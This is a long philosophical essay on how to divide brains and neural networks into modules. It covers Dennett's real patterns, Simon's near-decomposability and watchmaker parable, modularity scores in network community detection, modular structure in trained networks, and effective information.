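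The philosopher John Haugeland raised a different difficulty in "Pattern and Being" (1993). According to a contributor to *Reading for Feburary* (2016), an online reading group, Haugeland thinks we perceive a pattern objectively only if standards govern the whole domain it belongs to. In chess, for example, a carved piece of wood is a knight because of the rules about how knights move. Without those rules it wouldn't be a knight, however many bits we saved by describing it as one. If specialists are like knights, A–B could pass Dennett's test and still not be a specialist, because global workspace theory also requires specialists to compete for the workspace and receive its broadcasts. Compression would then help us find candidates, but we would need the theory to determine which of them count.

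### Too many patterns

Dennett's criterion counts many patterns as real, so later philosophers have tried to tighten it. James Ladyman and Don Ross (2007), in *Every Thing Must Go*, added that a real pattern must carry over to unobserved cases and must not be redundant. Suñé and Martínez argue that Ladyman and Ross's formal definition fails to exclude redundant patterns. They build a data set by joining three random strings of 200 megabytes each and writing the result twice. The first string is a real pattern in this data set, since it occurs in both halves. If 200 megabytes of unrelated noise are attached to that string, the padded version is useful only because of the original string. It still meets the definition, because it carries information about the data and nothing shorter than it can reproduce the whole data set.

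Their solution is to call a pattern Q dispensable if there is a simpler pattern P such that, once we have P, adding Q does not shorten the description of the data any further. In symbols, where K(D|P) is the length of the shortest program that prints the data D when given P,

K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

The padded string is dispensable because the original string predicts just as well. Likewise, if someone proposes a module made of A, B and a unit that affects nothing we want to predict, we can drop it in favour of A–B. But the rule does not eliminate either the pairs or the full list of links. The pairs are simpler, while the full list predicts better because it includes the cross links.

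McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, thinks no such tightening can succeed. We can write any data set as the sum of any pattern we choose and a remainder. Oceanographers find several patterns in the height of the sea's surface, including a bulge at the equator due to the earth's rotation and smaller hills and valleys due to uneven gravity. McAllister sees no objective level of noise at which such patterns stop being real. Since something in the world causes every component of the data, he concludes that all patterns are real.

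The conclusion doesn't follow. We could add the outline of a chess knight to a map of the sea and subtract it again in the remainder, and the total would still equal the original map. Because this works for any sea, the knight fails even the weak requirement that a pattern carry information about the data.

McAllister has a better argument about noise. A cause can leave the same trace in two data sets, but that trace may give the best compression of only one of them because other causes have changed. Similarly, a pair of units might seem to disappear from a noisy recording even though its links were as strong as ever. We can guard against this by silencing or overwriting the units as well as recording them. Ladyman makes a similar point about science in general, where real objects show up in several kinds of evidence. He thinks the Game of Life is misleading here because the grid is the only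 evidence of a glider.

More evidence won't remove one remaining difficulty. The four independent sums and differences that Chalmers's requirement of distinct places excluded also take less computation to predict than the pairs. From one step to the next, we multiply the difference within each pair by −1, the total for all four units by 1 + 2w, and the difference between the pairs' totals by 1 − 2w. These four multiplications predict the quantities without error, even in the loose setting. Compression therefore favours these quantities over the pairs, and it gives us no reason to add the requirement that excludes them.

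Repetition also makes things easier to compress. Petersen proposes that some things form a whole only if the best compression of everything around them refers to that whole. By this test, a lump of clay and the table it sits on don't form a whole, because describing them together saves nothing. But two similar coins can form a new object when they touch, because after describing one we can say "the same again here". The philosopher Peter van Inwagen found this incredible when he pushed two quarters together in front of Petersen. Petersen accepts the result as a small drawback of his theory. It is a bigger problem for anyone counting modules by their boundaries, since two identical circuits could lie side by side and compress well as one pattern without ever exchanging a signal.

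## Rooms that exchange heat and parts that barely interact

Two circuits that never exchange a signal are separate parts, however well they compress together. The social scientist Herbert Simon based an account of parts on this idea. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible, and he illustrates this with a building.

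### Heat in a building

The building's outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and each room is divided into cubicles by thin partitions that insulate poorly. Each cubicle has a thermometer. Suppose the cubicles start at very different temperatures. After several hours, the thermometers in any one room show nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

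According to Simon, each subsystem of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, it depends on them only through an aggregate, which in his example is a room's average temperature. His diagram has eight cubicles in three rooms, so once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room gives as much information as one per cubicle.

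The mathematics is the Simon–Ando result, from Simon and Ando's earlier paper *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961). They showed that one can represent such a system as a set of independent subsystems, which describe the short run, plus one aggregate system, which has a single variable for each subsystem and describes the long run.

### The four units as cubicles

Suppose A, B, C and D are cubicles, and heat flows along each link at a rate equal to the link's strength times the difference in temperature. If the letters stand for temperatures, A changes at the rate

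(B − A) + w(C − A) + w(D − A).

B changes at the rate (A − B) + w(C − B) + w(D − B). Subtracting the second expression from the first gives −(2 + 2w)(A − B), so the difference within a pair decays at rate 2 + 2w. After time t, it is e^(−(2 + 2w)t) times its starting value. By a similar calculation, the difference between the two pairs' averages decays at rate 4w. These rates are 2.02 and 0.04 in the tight setting, and 3 and 2 in the loose setting.

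Let A start at 40 degrees, B and C at 20, and D at 0. The units in each pair then differ by 20 degrees, and so do the pairs' averages, 30 and 10. The table shows how these differences shrink.

| Time | Tight: inside a pair | Tight: between pairs | Loose: inside a pair | Loose: between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| 1 | 2.65 | 19.22 | 1.00 | 2.71 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 18.46 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
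| 10 | 0.00 | 13.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

B and C start at the same temperature, but by time 2 in the tight setting B is at about 29 degrees and C at about 11, because each has nearly matched its partner.

Suppose we ignore differences of less than one degree. In the tight setting, two temperatures are enough to describe the network from about time 1.5 to time 75. Before that we need four, and afterwards we need only one. In the loose setting, two temperatures are the right number only from about time 1 to time 1.5, because by the time the temperatures within each pair match, the temperatures of the pairs almost match too.

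The number of parts we should count therefore depends on the time scale we are studying. Someone studying the first moments of the tight network should count four parts, and someone studying the middle period should count two. But we don't choose the ratio between the times at which the middle period ends and starts. If we ignore only differences of less than a tenth of a degree, the period starts and ends later, but it still ends about 50 times later than it starts, because 50 is the ratio of the two decay rates. In the loose setting the ratio is 1.5. The tight network has a natural division into two in the sense that its ratio is large regardless of which differences we ignore, and this favours the plural-carvings view over the conventional one.

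There is still no sharp line between having a natural division and lacking one. The ratio is (1 + w)/(2w), which falls smoothly as w rises and reaches 1 when w is 1 and all six links are equally strong. Simon accepts this, saying that the number of systems that count as nearly decomposable depends on how good an approximation we insist on.

Some systems have a large gap between their strong and weak links, so the exact cut-off matters less. Simon's example is chemical bonds. Breaking a typical covalent bond takes 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while breaking a hydrogen bond takes about 10. In a substance held together by only these two kinds of bond, any cut-off between 10 and 80 gives the same division into molecules.

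Each group must hold together internally, as well as having only weak links to other groups. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) relates the accuracy of the Simon–Ando approximation to the strongest coupling between groups and to properties of the groups themselves, including how hard each one is to divide further. If the A–B link had a strength of only 0.01, for instance, A's temperature would match B's no faster than it matched C's, so A and B would not form a part.

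### A part that connects to everything

Simon found one exception in economics. Most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but consumption has strong links to nearly all of them, so he adjusted his idea of decomposability to give consumption a special role.

A global workspace is in a similar position. Suppose we add a fifth unit to the tight network and link it to each of the other four with strength 1. Both decay rates then rise by 1, to 3.02 and 1.04, and their ratio falls from about 50 to about 3. A workspace that constantly exchanged strong signals with every specialist would therefore largely erase the boundaries between specialists. To find the specialists by this method, an analyst has to set the workspace aside, as Simon did with consumption, or study the system while little is passing through the workspace. The theory allows for such periods, because most specialists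 work unconsciously most of the time.

Nerve signals also differ from heat in that a weak signal can have a large effect on a unit close to its firing threshold, whereas a small leak of heat has a small effect. If room C had a furnace that switched on at 19 degrees, a slight draught from room D could trigger it and change the temperature of the whole building. In networks with thresholds, link strengths are therefore only a first guide to the parts, and we also need to see what happens when we disturb the parts.

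Simon's approach also allows a single part to be spread across distant places. In most physical and biological systems, things that interact strongly are close together, but Simon points out that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong and very specific interactions over long distances. Two distant patches of cortex could therefore belong to the same part, while two neighbouring patches could belong to different parts.

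### The two watchmakers

Simon says that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all imaginable systems, yet they are common in nature. He explains this with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones. When he is interrupted, he loses only the small assembly he is working on.

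Simon supposes a one-in-a-hundred chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. He estimates that Tempus will then take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

The true factor on these assumptions is about 2,000. If p is the chance of an interruption at each part, the average number of parts that someone has to place to complete an assembly of n parts is

[(1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1] / p.

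With p = 0.01, this is about 2.3 million for Tempus. Hora needs about 10.6 for each of his 111 assemblies, or about 1,170 in total. Simon's estimate is too high because he counts only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although nine attempts in ten succeed and use all ten parts.

The error barely affects the argument, but the value of p matters a lot, because building in stages helps only when interruptions are fairly common. If p is 0.001, Tempus takes only about 1.5 times as long as Hora. If p is 0.0001, Tempus is slightly faster, because Hora has to place 1,110 pieces while Tempus places 1,000.

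Simon warns against taking his number seriously for biology. He concludes that complex systems evolve much faster when they have stable intermediate forms. That is plausible, but it doesn't imply that the finished systems are nearly decomposable. Hora's subassemblies have to hold together when he puts them down, but they could still interact strongly in the finished watch. An intermediate form also doesn't have to be a piece of the later one. An animal's ancestors were whole animals, and a small, thoroughly interconnected brain could be a stable stage on the way to a larger one.

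Evolution may also add links between parts that began as separate. Bechtel and Huang, in *Philosophy of Neuroscience*, compare evolution to a programmer who patches old code instead of redesigning it. If a new connection between two existing control systems helps the animal, evolution tends to keep it, even if it cuts across the earlier organization. They conclude that there is "no principled reason" for a hierarchy to last. They mean a hierarchy of command, in which higher controllers direct lower ones, whereas Simon meant parts nested inside parts. But if the new connections are strong enough, they could break down his kind of hierarchy too, since each one acts like an increase in w.

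*Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (Wimsatt, 2006) quotes a related contrast drawn by the biologist Richard Levins. In a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit, we can learn everything about each part by studying it alone. In an evolved system, the subsystems have developed together and "are not even obviously separable". Hora's watch is a composed system, so it may be a poor guide to brains.

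Simon also suggested that near-decomposability may seem so common because complex systems without separable parts are too hard for us to understand, or even to notice, so we mostly study systems that have them. He thought evolution was at least half the explanation and left the rest open. We therefore have to find out case by case whether a particular brain or network is nearly decomposable.

### Guessing at tasks and looking for their places

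Researchers usually have to look for parts before they know how strongly those parts interact. Bechtel and Richardson, in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), describe two rules of thumb biologists have used. Decomposition means working out which smaller tasks could together produce what the system does. Localization means finding a component that performs each task.

Phrenology used both. Around 1800, the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall divided the mind into 27 faculties, including memory for words and a tendency to destroy things, and assigned each to its own organ in the brain. He assumed that a strong faculty had a large organ, and that a large organ made a bump in the skull, so he looked for bumps on people with an unusually strong faculty. The bumps were worthless as evidence, because the skull doesn't follow the shape of the brain closely enough. But better measurements would not have fixed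 Gall's other mistake, which was to settle his list of faculties first and use anatomy only to confirm it. He could not have learned from the brain that he had divided the mind in the wrong way.

Pierre Flourens opposed him with experiments. In the 1820s, he removed parts of the brains of birds and other animals and watched what they could still do. He concluded that the cerebellum coordinates movement and that the cerebral hemispheres are responsible for perception and will. He found no further division within the hemispheres, because all the faculties seemed to weaken together as he cut away more tissue.

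Flourens therefore accepted localization at a coarse grain and rejected it at a finer one, but he had better evidence for the first claim than for the second. A cut across several specialized areas damages several abilities at once, so the tissue will seem unspecialized even if it isn't. In the four-unit example, someone who silenced A and C together would impair the reading of both the lamp and the buzzer, and might conclude that the network has only one part.

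*Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) describes how such guesses tend to improve. Researchers often begin with a direct localization, which assigns a whole ability to one component, as Paul Broca did in 1861 when he assigned articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex. New evidence then leads them to divide the ability into several tasks performed in different places, as Carl Wernicke did with language in 1874. Bechtel and Richardson call this a complex localization. It still assumes that signals pass through the components in one direction.

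That assumption fails in what they call integrated systems, where later components also influence earlier ones. Bechtel cites a map of the macaque's visual system that has 32 areas and about 300 connections between them, roughly a third of those possible. Most of these connections run in both directions. Yet single-cell recordings suggest that some areas mainly process colour, while others process shape or movement. Bechtel concludes that components need only "first-order independence", enough to say what each one does, even though the others constantly modify it.

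This is a much weaker requirement than Simon's. The governor that James Watt used on his steam engines shows the difference. A flywheel turns a spindle with hinged arms. When the wheel speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the wheel. When the wheel slows down, the arms drop and open the valve. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that such a device has no components with separate tasks, unlike a computer program that measures the speed, compares it with a target and adjusts the valve. Bechtel replies that the wheel, the arms and the valve each do a different job, although their jobs don't match the steps of the program.

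Bechtel is right that the governor's parts have distinct jobs, and in that sense they are modules. But the governor works only because its parts keep affecting one another, so they are poor candidates for modules in the sense of parts whose interactions are mostly internal. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, makes a similar point about Bechtel and Richardson's work. It argues that near-decomposability is the wrong kind of modularity to look for in such pathways, so its absence doesn't show that biochemists are wrong to study the pathways' parts separately.

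Bechtel also cites an artificial network that seems to divide its own labour. Jacobs, Jordan and Barto (1991) built a system from three smaller networks and a gate that selected which one responded to each input. The system had to report either which letter it was shown or where the letter was. During training, one network came to handle location and another, which had an extra layer of units, came to handle identity. The researchers did not assign these tasks, but they did supply the three separate networks. The experiment therefore shows that training can assign tasks to existing parts, but not that it can create the boundaries between them.

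### Boundaries that do not coincide

Simon's criterion and Bechtel's can therefore disagree about the same system. Wimsatt thinks such disagreements are normal in living things, because several partial descriptions can all be true of one organism and each can divide it into different parts. In *Functional Complexity in Organisms*, McShea (2000) likewise notes that functional units do not always match discrete structures. He cites the fight-or-flight response, a function that seems to be spread across the body.

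Suppose that, of the four units, A and C respond to one chemical and B and D to another, while one blood vessel supplies A and D and a second supplies B and C. The links group A with B and C with D. A drug that blocks the first chemical silences A and C together, and a blockage in the first vessel silences A and D. These are the three possible ways to divide four units into pairs, and each follows a real physical boundary. The three divisions conflict with one another, unlike the linked pairs and the single units, which differ only in grain.

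To follow the drug's effects, we need both the chemical division and the one based on links, because the drug silences A and C, and their silence then affects B and D through the links. Wimsatt argues more generally that when descriptions divide a system differently, we have to trace causes from the parts in one description to the parts in another. A pluralist can accept all three divisions as real. Someone who holds the explanandum-relative view will add that none of them is the network's set of modules until we say whether we are explaining the spread of signals, the effects of a drug or the effects of a stroke.

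Sometimes the boundaries do coincide, which is evidence that a part is more than a product of one method. Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, calls something robust if we can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. If three independent methods each have a one-in-five chance of error, the chance that all three are wrong is only one in 125. His example of a failure is the mesosome, which biologists once took for a new component of bacterial cells. It showed up under several treatments, but its size and number depended on how the cells were prepared, and most biologists now think the preparation produced it.

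The methods have to be independent. Wimsatt points out that the designers of newer IQ tests chose questions partly because the results agreed with older tests, so the agreement between the tests proves less than it seems to. Similarly, ease of prediction and slow heat exchange both favour treating A–B as a part, but both follow from the same link strengths, so they count as one piece of evidence.

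## Dividing a map of brain connections into communities

Neuroscientists also use links to find the parts of a whole brain. They describe the brain as a network of points and links, then run a program that sorts the points into groups with strong links inside and weak links between. These groups, which network scientists call communities, are modules in the sense of parts with a boundary, but the procedure doesn't identify what each one does. The program starts without a list of faculties, so this method avoids Gall's mistake. But the analyst still has to decide what the points and links stand for, and how to score one grouping against another.

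### From a brain to a graph

Colombo's *Moving Forward (and Beyond) the Modularity Debate* lists the usual steps. Researchers choose the nodes, which may be single cells, populations of cells or whole regions of cortex. They choose what counts as a link, enter all the links in a table, and analyse the table.

There are three common kinds of link. A structural link is a physical connection, such as a bundle of nerve fibres. A functional link is a statistical association between the activity of two nodes, whether or not any fibre joins them. An effective link is a causal influence of one node on another. The kind of link used can change which nodes are grouped together. If the lamp and the buzzer in the four-unit example usually come on at the same time, A and C will rise and fall together, and a functional graph will link them strongly even in the tight setting.

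Researchers may also discard weak links as noise. Suppose two people study the loose setting, where the links have strengths 1 and 0.5. One discards links below 0.6 and finds two pairs with no links between them. The other discards links below 0.4, treats the surviving links as equal, and finds six identical links, which give no reason to divide the network.

### A score for each division

The physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced the best-known way of scoring a division in 2004. They called the score modularity, or Q. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, also discuss a later version with a resolution parameter, here called g:

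Q = Σ [e/m − g(d/2m)²].

The sum runs over the groups. For each group, e is the total strength of the links inside it. To find d, we add up the strengths of all the links of each unit in the group, so links inside the group count twice. The total strength of all the links in the network is m. The first term is the share of the network's link strength that lies inside the group. In Newman and Girvan's original score, g is 1, and the second term is then the share we would expect inside the group if we cut every link in half and joined the halves at random.

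In the tight setting, m is 2.04. The pair A–B has e = 1 and d = 2.04, so it contributes 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24. The other pair contributes the same, which makes Q = 0.48.

| Division | Q for any w and g | Tight, g = 1 | Loose, g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole | 1 − g | 0 | 0 |
| A–B and C–D | 1/(1 + 2w) − g/2 | 0.48 | 0 |
| A–C and B–D | w/(1 + 2w) − g/2 | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Four single units | −g/4 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

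None of the other eleven divisions ever scores higher than the best of these. With g = 1, the tight network clearly has two groups, while the loose one is exactly at the boundary between two groups and one. The count changes at w = 0.5 only because g is 1, and with g = 0.5 it would change at about w = 0.17.

Larger values of g produce smaller groups, and Good and colleagues see no way to identify the "correct" value without already having a definition of a true module. But instead of choosing a value, we can try them all and look for groupings that stay the same over a wide range. The pairs score best when g lies between 4w/(1 + 2w) and 4/(1 + 2w), which is from about 0.04 to 3.92 in the tight network and from 1 to 2 in the loose one. The top of the range is always 1/w times the bottom, so the ratio is 100 in the tight network and 2 in the loose one. These ratios don't depend on the choice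 of g, and they measure how distinct the pairs are, like the ratios of decay rates in Simon's building.

### Distant units can change the count

Because m covers the whole network, the best division of one region can depend on what the analyst includes elsewhere. Suppose we put copies of the tight network in one table, with no links between copies. With g = 1, merging two groups raises Q whenever the link strength between them is greater than d₁d₂/2m, the strength that random joining would produce. The actual strength between A–B and C–D is 0.04, and the expected strength is 1.02 divided by the number of copies, which is 0.041 for 25 copies and 0.039 for 26. Merging the two groups therefore raises Q once there are 26 copies, and the highest-scoring division then puts A, B, C and D in one group, even though those four units and their links have not changed.

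Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, discovered that maximizing modularity (Q) can merge distinct groups of nodes. Their clearest example is a ring of cliques, which are sets of nodes that all link to one another, with a single link joining each clique to the next. With 30 cliques of five nodes each, treating each clique as a module gives Q = 0.876, but merging them into neighbouring pairs gives 0.888. With 20 cliques, keeping them separate would give a higher Q than pairing them.

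This is a serious problem for the claim that the division with the highest Q shows a system's real modules, because whether two groups of neurons are one part or two should not depend on whether the scan also covered the cerebellum. It is a smaller problem for the claim that the tight network has two natural parts. With 26 copies, both ends of the range of g in which the pairs score best are 26 times larger, so the upper end is still 100 times the lower end. Someone who tries a wide range of values will still find the pairs.

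Another solution is to use a score that ignores the rest of the network. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) reports a proof that one such score, the Constant Potts Model, avoids the resolution limit under one definition, though the paper argues that this definition doesn't cover the whole problem. The analyst sets a fixed amount per pair of units, and the model compares the link strength inside a group with that amount. For the four units, the division into pairs scores best if the amount is between w and 1. The analyst still has to choose a number, but the top of this range is again 1/w times the bottom, and distant copies don't change it.

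Fortunato and Barthélemy also examined real networks, including the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, represented as 306 neurons with 2,345 links. The highest-scoring division they found had four modules and scored 0.40. When they searched inside each of these modules, they found 15 smaller ones in all, and that division scored 0.36. Each of the 15 had more internal links than expected by chance. The two divisions differ only in how finely they split the network, so a pluralist can accept both. Someone who thinks there is one correct division has to explain why a difference of 0.04 should determine which it is.

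### Many divisions with almost the same score

The ring of 30 cliques has two best divisions, both scoring 0.888. One pairs the first clique with the second, the third with the fourth and so on. The other starts one place later, pairing the second with the third, so every clique has a different partner. Nothing in the causal structure favors either division, because every clique is connected to the rest of the ring in the same way.

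Good and colleagues show that modular networks typically have a huge number of divisions that score almost as well as the best one. In a network of 20 weakly connected groups of similar size, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 0.005. If the groups form a chain, we can put a boundary or not at each of the 19 places where two groups meet, which gives 2¹⁹, or 524,288, divisions. Many of these score close to the best, and networks with more links between groups have even more such divisions. As a result, the best division is hardest to find in the most modular networks.

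Near-ties matter less if the high-scoring divisions have something in common. When Good and colleagues sampled about 1,000 divisions of a ring of 24 cliques, the high-scoring ones combined whole cliques in different ways. An analyst could therefore recover the cliques by checking which nodes are nearly always grouped together.

They found less agreement in a real network, the 482-node network of chemical reactions in the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*. Divisions with similar scores often placed the nodes of the largest modules differently, and disagreements about the two largest accounted for almost half of the total difference between divisions. High-scoring divisions agreed more about the largest modules in a randomly rewired version of the network than in the real one. A biologist who reported just one division would be reporting whichever one the search program happened to find. Still,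 whether a network has groups that nearly every good division preserves is a fact about the network, and the conventional view doesn't explain why the ring has them.

### High scores without modules

Imagine 100 identical nodes in a circle, each linked to its two neighbours. The circle has no boundaries, yet if we cut it into ten arcs of ten nodes, 90 of the 100 links fall inside an arc, and Q = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Fortunato and Barthélemy derive a maximum score of about 1 − 2/√L for a connected network with L links, so the circle scores about as high as any connected network with 100 links can. Shifting all ten cuts along by one node produces different arcs with the same score.

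Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral show in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* that random networks can also be modular purely by chance. A program that searches a huge number of possible divisions will usually find one that fits the accidental clumps. Researchers therefore need to know how well a comparable random network would score, and *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* provides estimates.

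We also can't compare raw scores between networks. Q tends to rise with the number of modules, and a division into two equal groups can score at most 0.5 when g is 1. The tight network's 0.48 is therefore close to the maximum, although it is much lower than the plain circle's 0.8.

A score well above the random baseline is evidence that something other than chance produced the grouping. But a low score relative to the baseline doesn't show that the clumps are unreal. If chance gave four units the links of the tight network, silencing A would still affect B a hundred times more than it affected C. Comparing a score with the baseline gives evidence about how the links arose, but it doesn't settle the carving problem, which is about the parts the system has now.

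### Working backwards to the groups

Some researchers start with a model of how the links might have arisen. In *Community Detection as an Inference Problem*, Hastings looks for the most likely assignment of nodes to groups, given the observed links. In the simplest model, each node belongs to a hidden group, and the chance of a link between two nodes depends only on their groups. The physicist Tiago Peixoto has developed versions that also choose the number of groups, by looking for the shortest message that describes first the groups and then the links. This is Dennett's test for a real pattern, with the language specified in advance. Extra groups lengthen the first part of the message, so the method adds a group only if doing so shortens the second part by more, which helps to exclude clumps that arose by chance.

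The answer still depends on the model. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, show this with a 34-member university karate club that the anthropologist Wayne Zachary studied in the 1970s. The club split in two after a dispute, and researchers often test their programs by checking whether the programs can recover the two factions from the friendships. But under the simple model, the most likely division into two groups separates leaders from followers. The division into factions is a second, lower peak in likelihood. If the model allows for some members having many more friends than others, the best division is much closer to the factions.

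Both patterns exist in the friendships regardless of what anyone wants to know, which supports the plural-carvings view. The pattern that comes first depends on the model, and we need different patterns to explain different things. The factions help explain who left with whom, while the division into leaders and followers might explain how quickly news reached everyone.

Peel and colleagues also prove two general results. The first is that we can't tell from the links alone which groups produced them, because different groups and processes could have produced exactly the same network. This seriously limits what a historian of the club can infer from its links. It matters less for the carving problem, since two networks with the same links and the same kinds of units will respond the same way to an ablation, however they arose.

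The second result is a "no free lunch" theorem. Averaged over every possible problem of finding groups in networks, all methods are equally accurate, so no method is best for everything. Methods may still differ in how well they work on brains, because most of the problems in that average involve networks that look nothing like a brain. Peel and colleagues point out that one method can beat the rest on a restricted class of problems. To find out which method is best for brains, we need to know something about how brains come to have their links, and the table of links doesn't contain that information.

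### Seven networks or 360 areas

Published atlases of the human cortex give very different counts. In 2011, a team led by Thomas Yeo published a division into seven networks and a finer one into 17. That same year, a team led by Jonathan Power built a map from 264 regions. In 2016, a team led by Matthew Glasser found 180 areas in each hemisphere.

Much of this difference comes from counting different things. Glasser's areas are patches of cortex with borders, whereas each of Yeo's networks can include patches in several distant places. The two atlases may therefore differ only in their level of detail. They conflict only if the border of a Yeo network cuts through a Glasser area, which comparing the totals can't show.

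Two studies can also find the same number of modules but group the brain's regions differently. Colombo cites two 2008 studies of structural links in the human cortex, one using 998 regions and the other 45, that both found six modules. This suggests that the number of large modules doesn't depend much on the choice of nodes, but it doesn't show that the same places fall into the same modules. In another study he cites, of people at rest, the large modules contained smaller ones, which contained still smaller ones. Six is then the count at one level, and an analyst who looks at lower levels will find more.

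Colombo uses such studies to argue that philosophers and psychologists should use network science to define modules. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor listed nine typical features of a module, such as handling only one kind of input and having little access to information elsewhere in the mind. He required a module to have most of them "to some interesting extent", but didn't say how much was enough. Later theorists defined a module by the function it is specialized for, but they often identified functions by guessing which problems our ancestors had to solve. Colombo objects that anyone can invent a module for an imaginary ancestral problem. Network methods, by contrast, use data about brains, make their assumptions explicit and give a definite number.

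He is right that a stated formula is easier to criticize than a story about the Stone Age. But a definite number isn't necessarily objective, since setting g to either 1 or 2 gives a definite count. *Community detection in networks* (2016), a guide for practitioners, calls the whole task "an ill-defined problem".

Colombo accepts that different methods may give different answers, though he thinks most methods agree reasonably well. He also accepts that the right choice of nodes depends partly on the research question and on what the researchers want, but he denies that this makes the choice arbitrary. That position is very close to the explanandum-relative view.

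### Groups of units in trained networks

An artificial network avoids some of these difficulties, because researchers can read every link exactly and silence any units. In early work around 2020, Daniel Filan and colleagues treated each unit as a node and the size of each weight as the strength of a link, then divided the units into groups so that little weight crossed between them. Trained networks were usually easier to divide than untrained ones, and often easier than random networks with the same distribution of weights.

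However, weights are an imperfect guide to what a network does. A unit may have large weights but never switch on, because a constant that the network adds to its input keeps it below its threshold. Two such units would look like a strongly connected part even though neither affects any output.

In *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* (2024), Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues grouped units by their activity instead. They trained a recurrent network, in which units feed back into one another, to compare two streams of noisy signals and report which had the higher average. They then measured how closely the activity of each pair of units rose and fell together, and maximized a version of Q. This gave four modules. One was active when the first stream was ahead, another when the second was, and the other two responded to the signal to wait before answering.

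Many neuroscientists doubt that such boundaries exist. They instead describe neural activity with a few overall patterns, to which every unit contributes to some degree. Tanner and colleagues compared this description with the modular one and found that the two captured nearly the same thing. On the comparison task, the average correlation between the modules' activity and the leading overall patterns was 0.89. When the researchers replaced each unit's activity with its module's average, the result correlated with the original at 0.71. The four module averages are a good summary for so few numbers, but they lose roughly half of the variation.

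Maximizing Q puts every unit in exactly one module whether or not the network has sharp boundaries, so the division can't settle the dispute. The ablations are better evidence. Tanner and colleagues cut the outgoing links of different modules and report that the modules contributed differently to the network's behaviour. They conclude that the boundaries are meaningful, but add that the question of whether the activity is modular "might not be well-posed", since the same network may behave modularly in some cases and not in others.

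### Boundaries without different jobs

A global workspace needs parts that do different jobs, and according to Salatiello, parts separated by a boundary usually do different jobs. Béna's 2026 thesis, *Physical Constraints and Functional Demands Shape Modular Neuromorphic Intelligence*, tests this claim.

The test used artificial networks whose structural modularity the experimenter could set in advance. For two equal subnetworks with g = 1, Q is 0.5 minus the share of link strength that crosses between them, so Q is 0.4 if a tenth crosses and 0.3 if a fifth does. Fortunato and Barthélemy say that researchers can usually take a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 as a clear sign of modules. Béna found that moderate structural modularity was not enough to make the subnetworks specialize.

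Specialization also required limited resources and an environment with separable features. In the four-unit example, if each pair has enough capacity to track both the lamp and the buzzer, training does not push either pair to specialize in one. And if the lamp and the buzzer always come on together, there are no separate tasks to divide between the pairs.

In further experiments, Béna gave each unit a position in space and penalized long links. The networks developed sparse, modular wiring that nobody had designed by hand, and they did better than unstructured networks on tasks that required combining several steps. But this modular wiring still appeared without corresponding specialization. A researcher who found the same wiring in a brain could correctly report several modules in the first sense without knowing whether the brain had more than one specialized part.

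Béna also found that a subnetwork's specialization can vary as the network runs. A Q calculated from the wiring can't reflect this, because the wiring stays the same. Functional links can change from moment to moment, but they show only which units are active together, and two units can be active together while doing different jobs.

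## An eight-state machine and measures that choose the grain

Every method so far requires the analyst to choose a number, such as the error to tolerate or the value of g. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by scoring every possible description of a system for causal influence and accepting the one that scores highest. If the score depended only on the system, the grain and the borders would too, as the single-carving view requires.

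### Setting every state equally often

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a way of choosing the grain in 2013. They used effective information, which measures how much a system's next state reveals about its current one when an experimenter sets every current state equally often. For a system with n states, the effective information in bits is

EI = (1/n) Σ p(t|s) log₂[p(t|s)/q(t)].

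The sum runs over all pairs of a starting state s and a next state t. Here p(t|s) is the chance that t follows s, and q(t) is the share of all trials that end in t. A switch that reliably turns a lamp on and off scores 1 bit, and a dial that reliably sets a lamp to any of 256 levels of brightness scores 8 bits.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, describes a machine with eight states. From any of states 1 to 7, it moves at random to one of those seven. State 8 always leads back to itself. If we start the machine in each state equally often, each state is also the result one time in eight. Starting in state 8 raises the chance of ending there from 1/8 to 1, which provides log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of information. Starting in any other state raises the chance of each of the first seven from 1/8 to 1/7, which provides log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. The average over the eight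 starting states is about 0.54 bits.

Now suppose we treat states 1 to 7 as a single state. The machine then has two states, each of which always leads to itself, and it scores 1 bit when we set each state equally often. Hoel and his co-authors call it causal emergence when a coarse description scores higher than the fine one. A coarse description has fewer states, so its maximum score is lower, but it may come closer to that maximum. Here the fine description scores 18 per cent of its 3-bit maximum, while the coarse one reaches its maximum of 1 bit.

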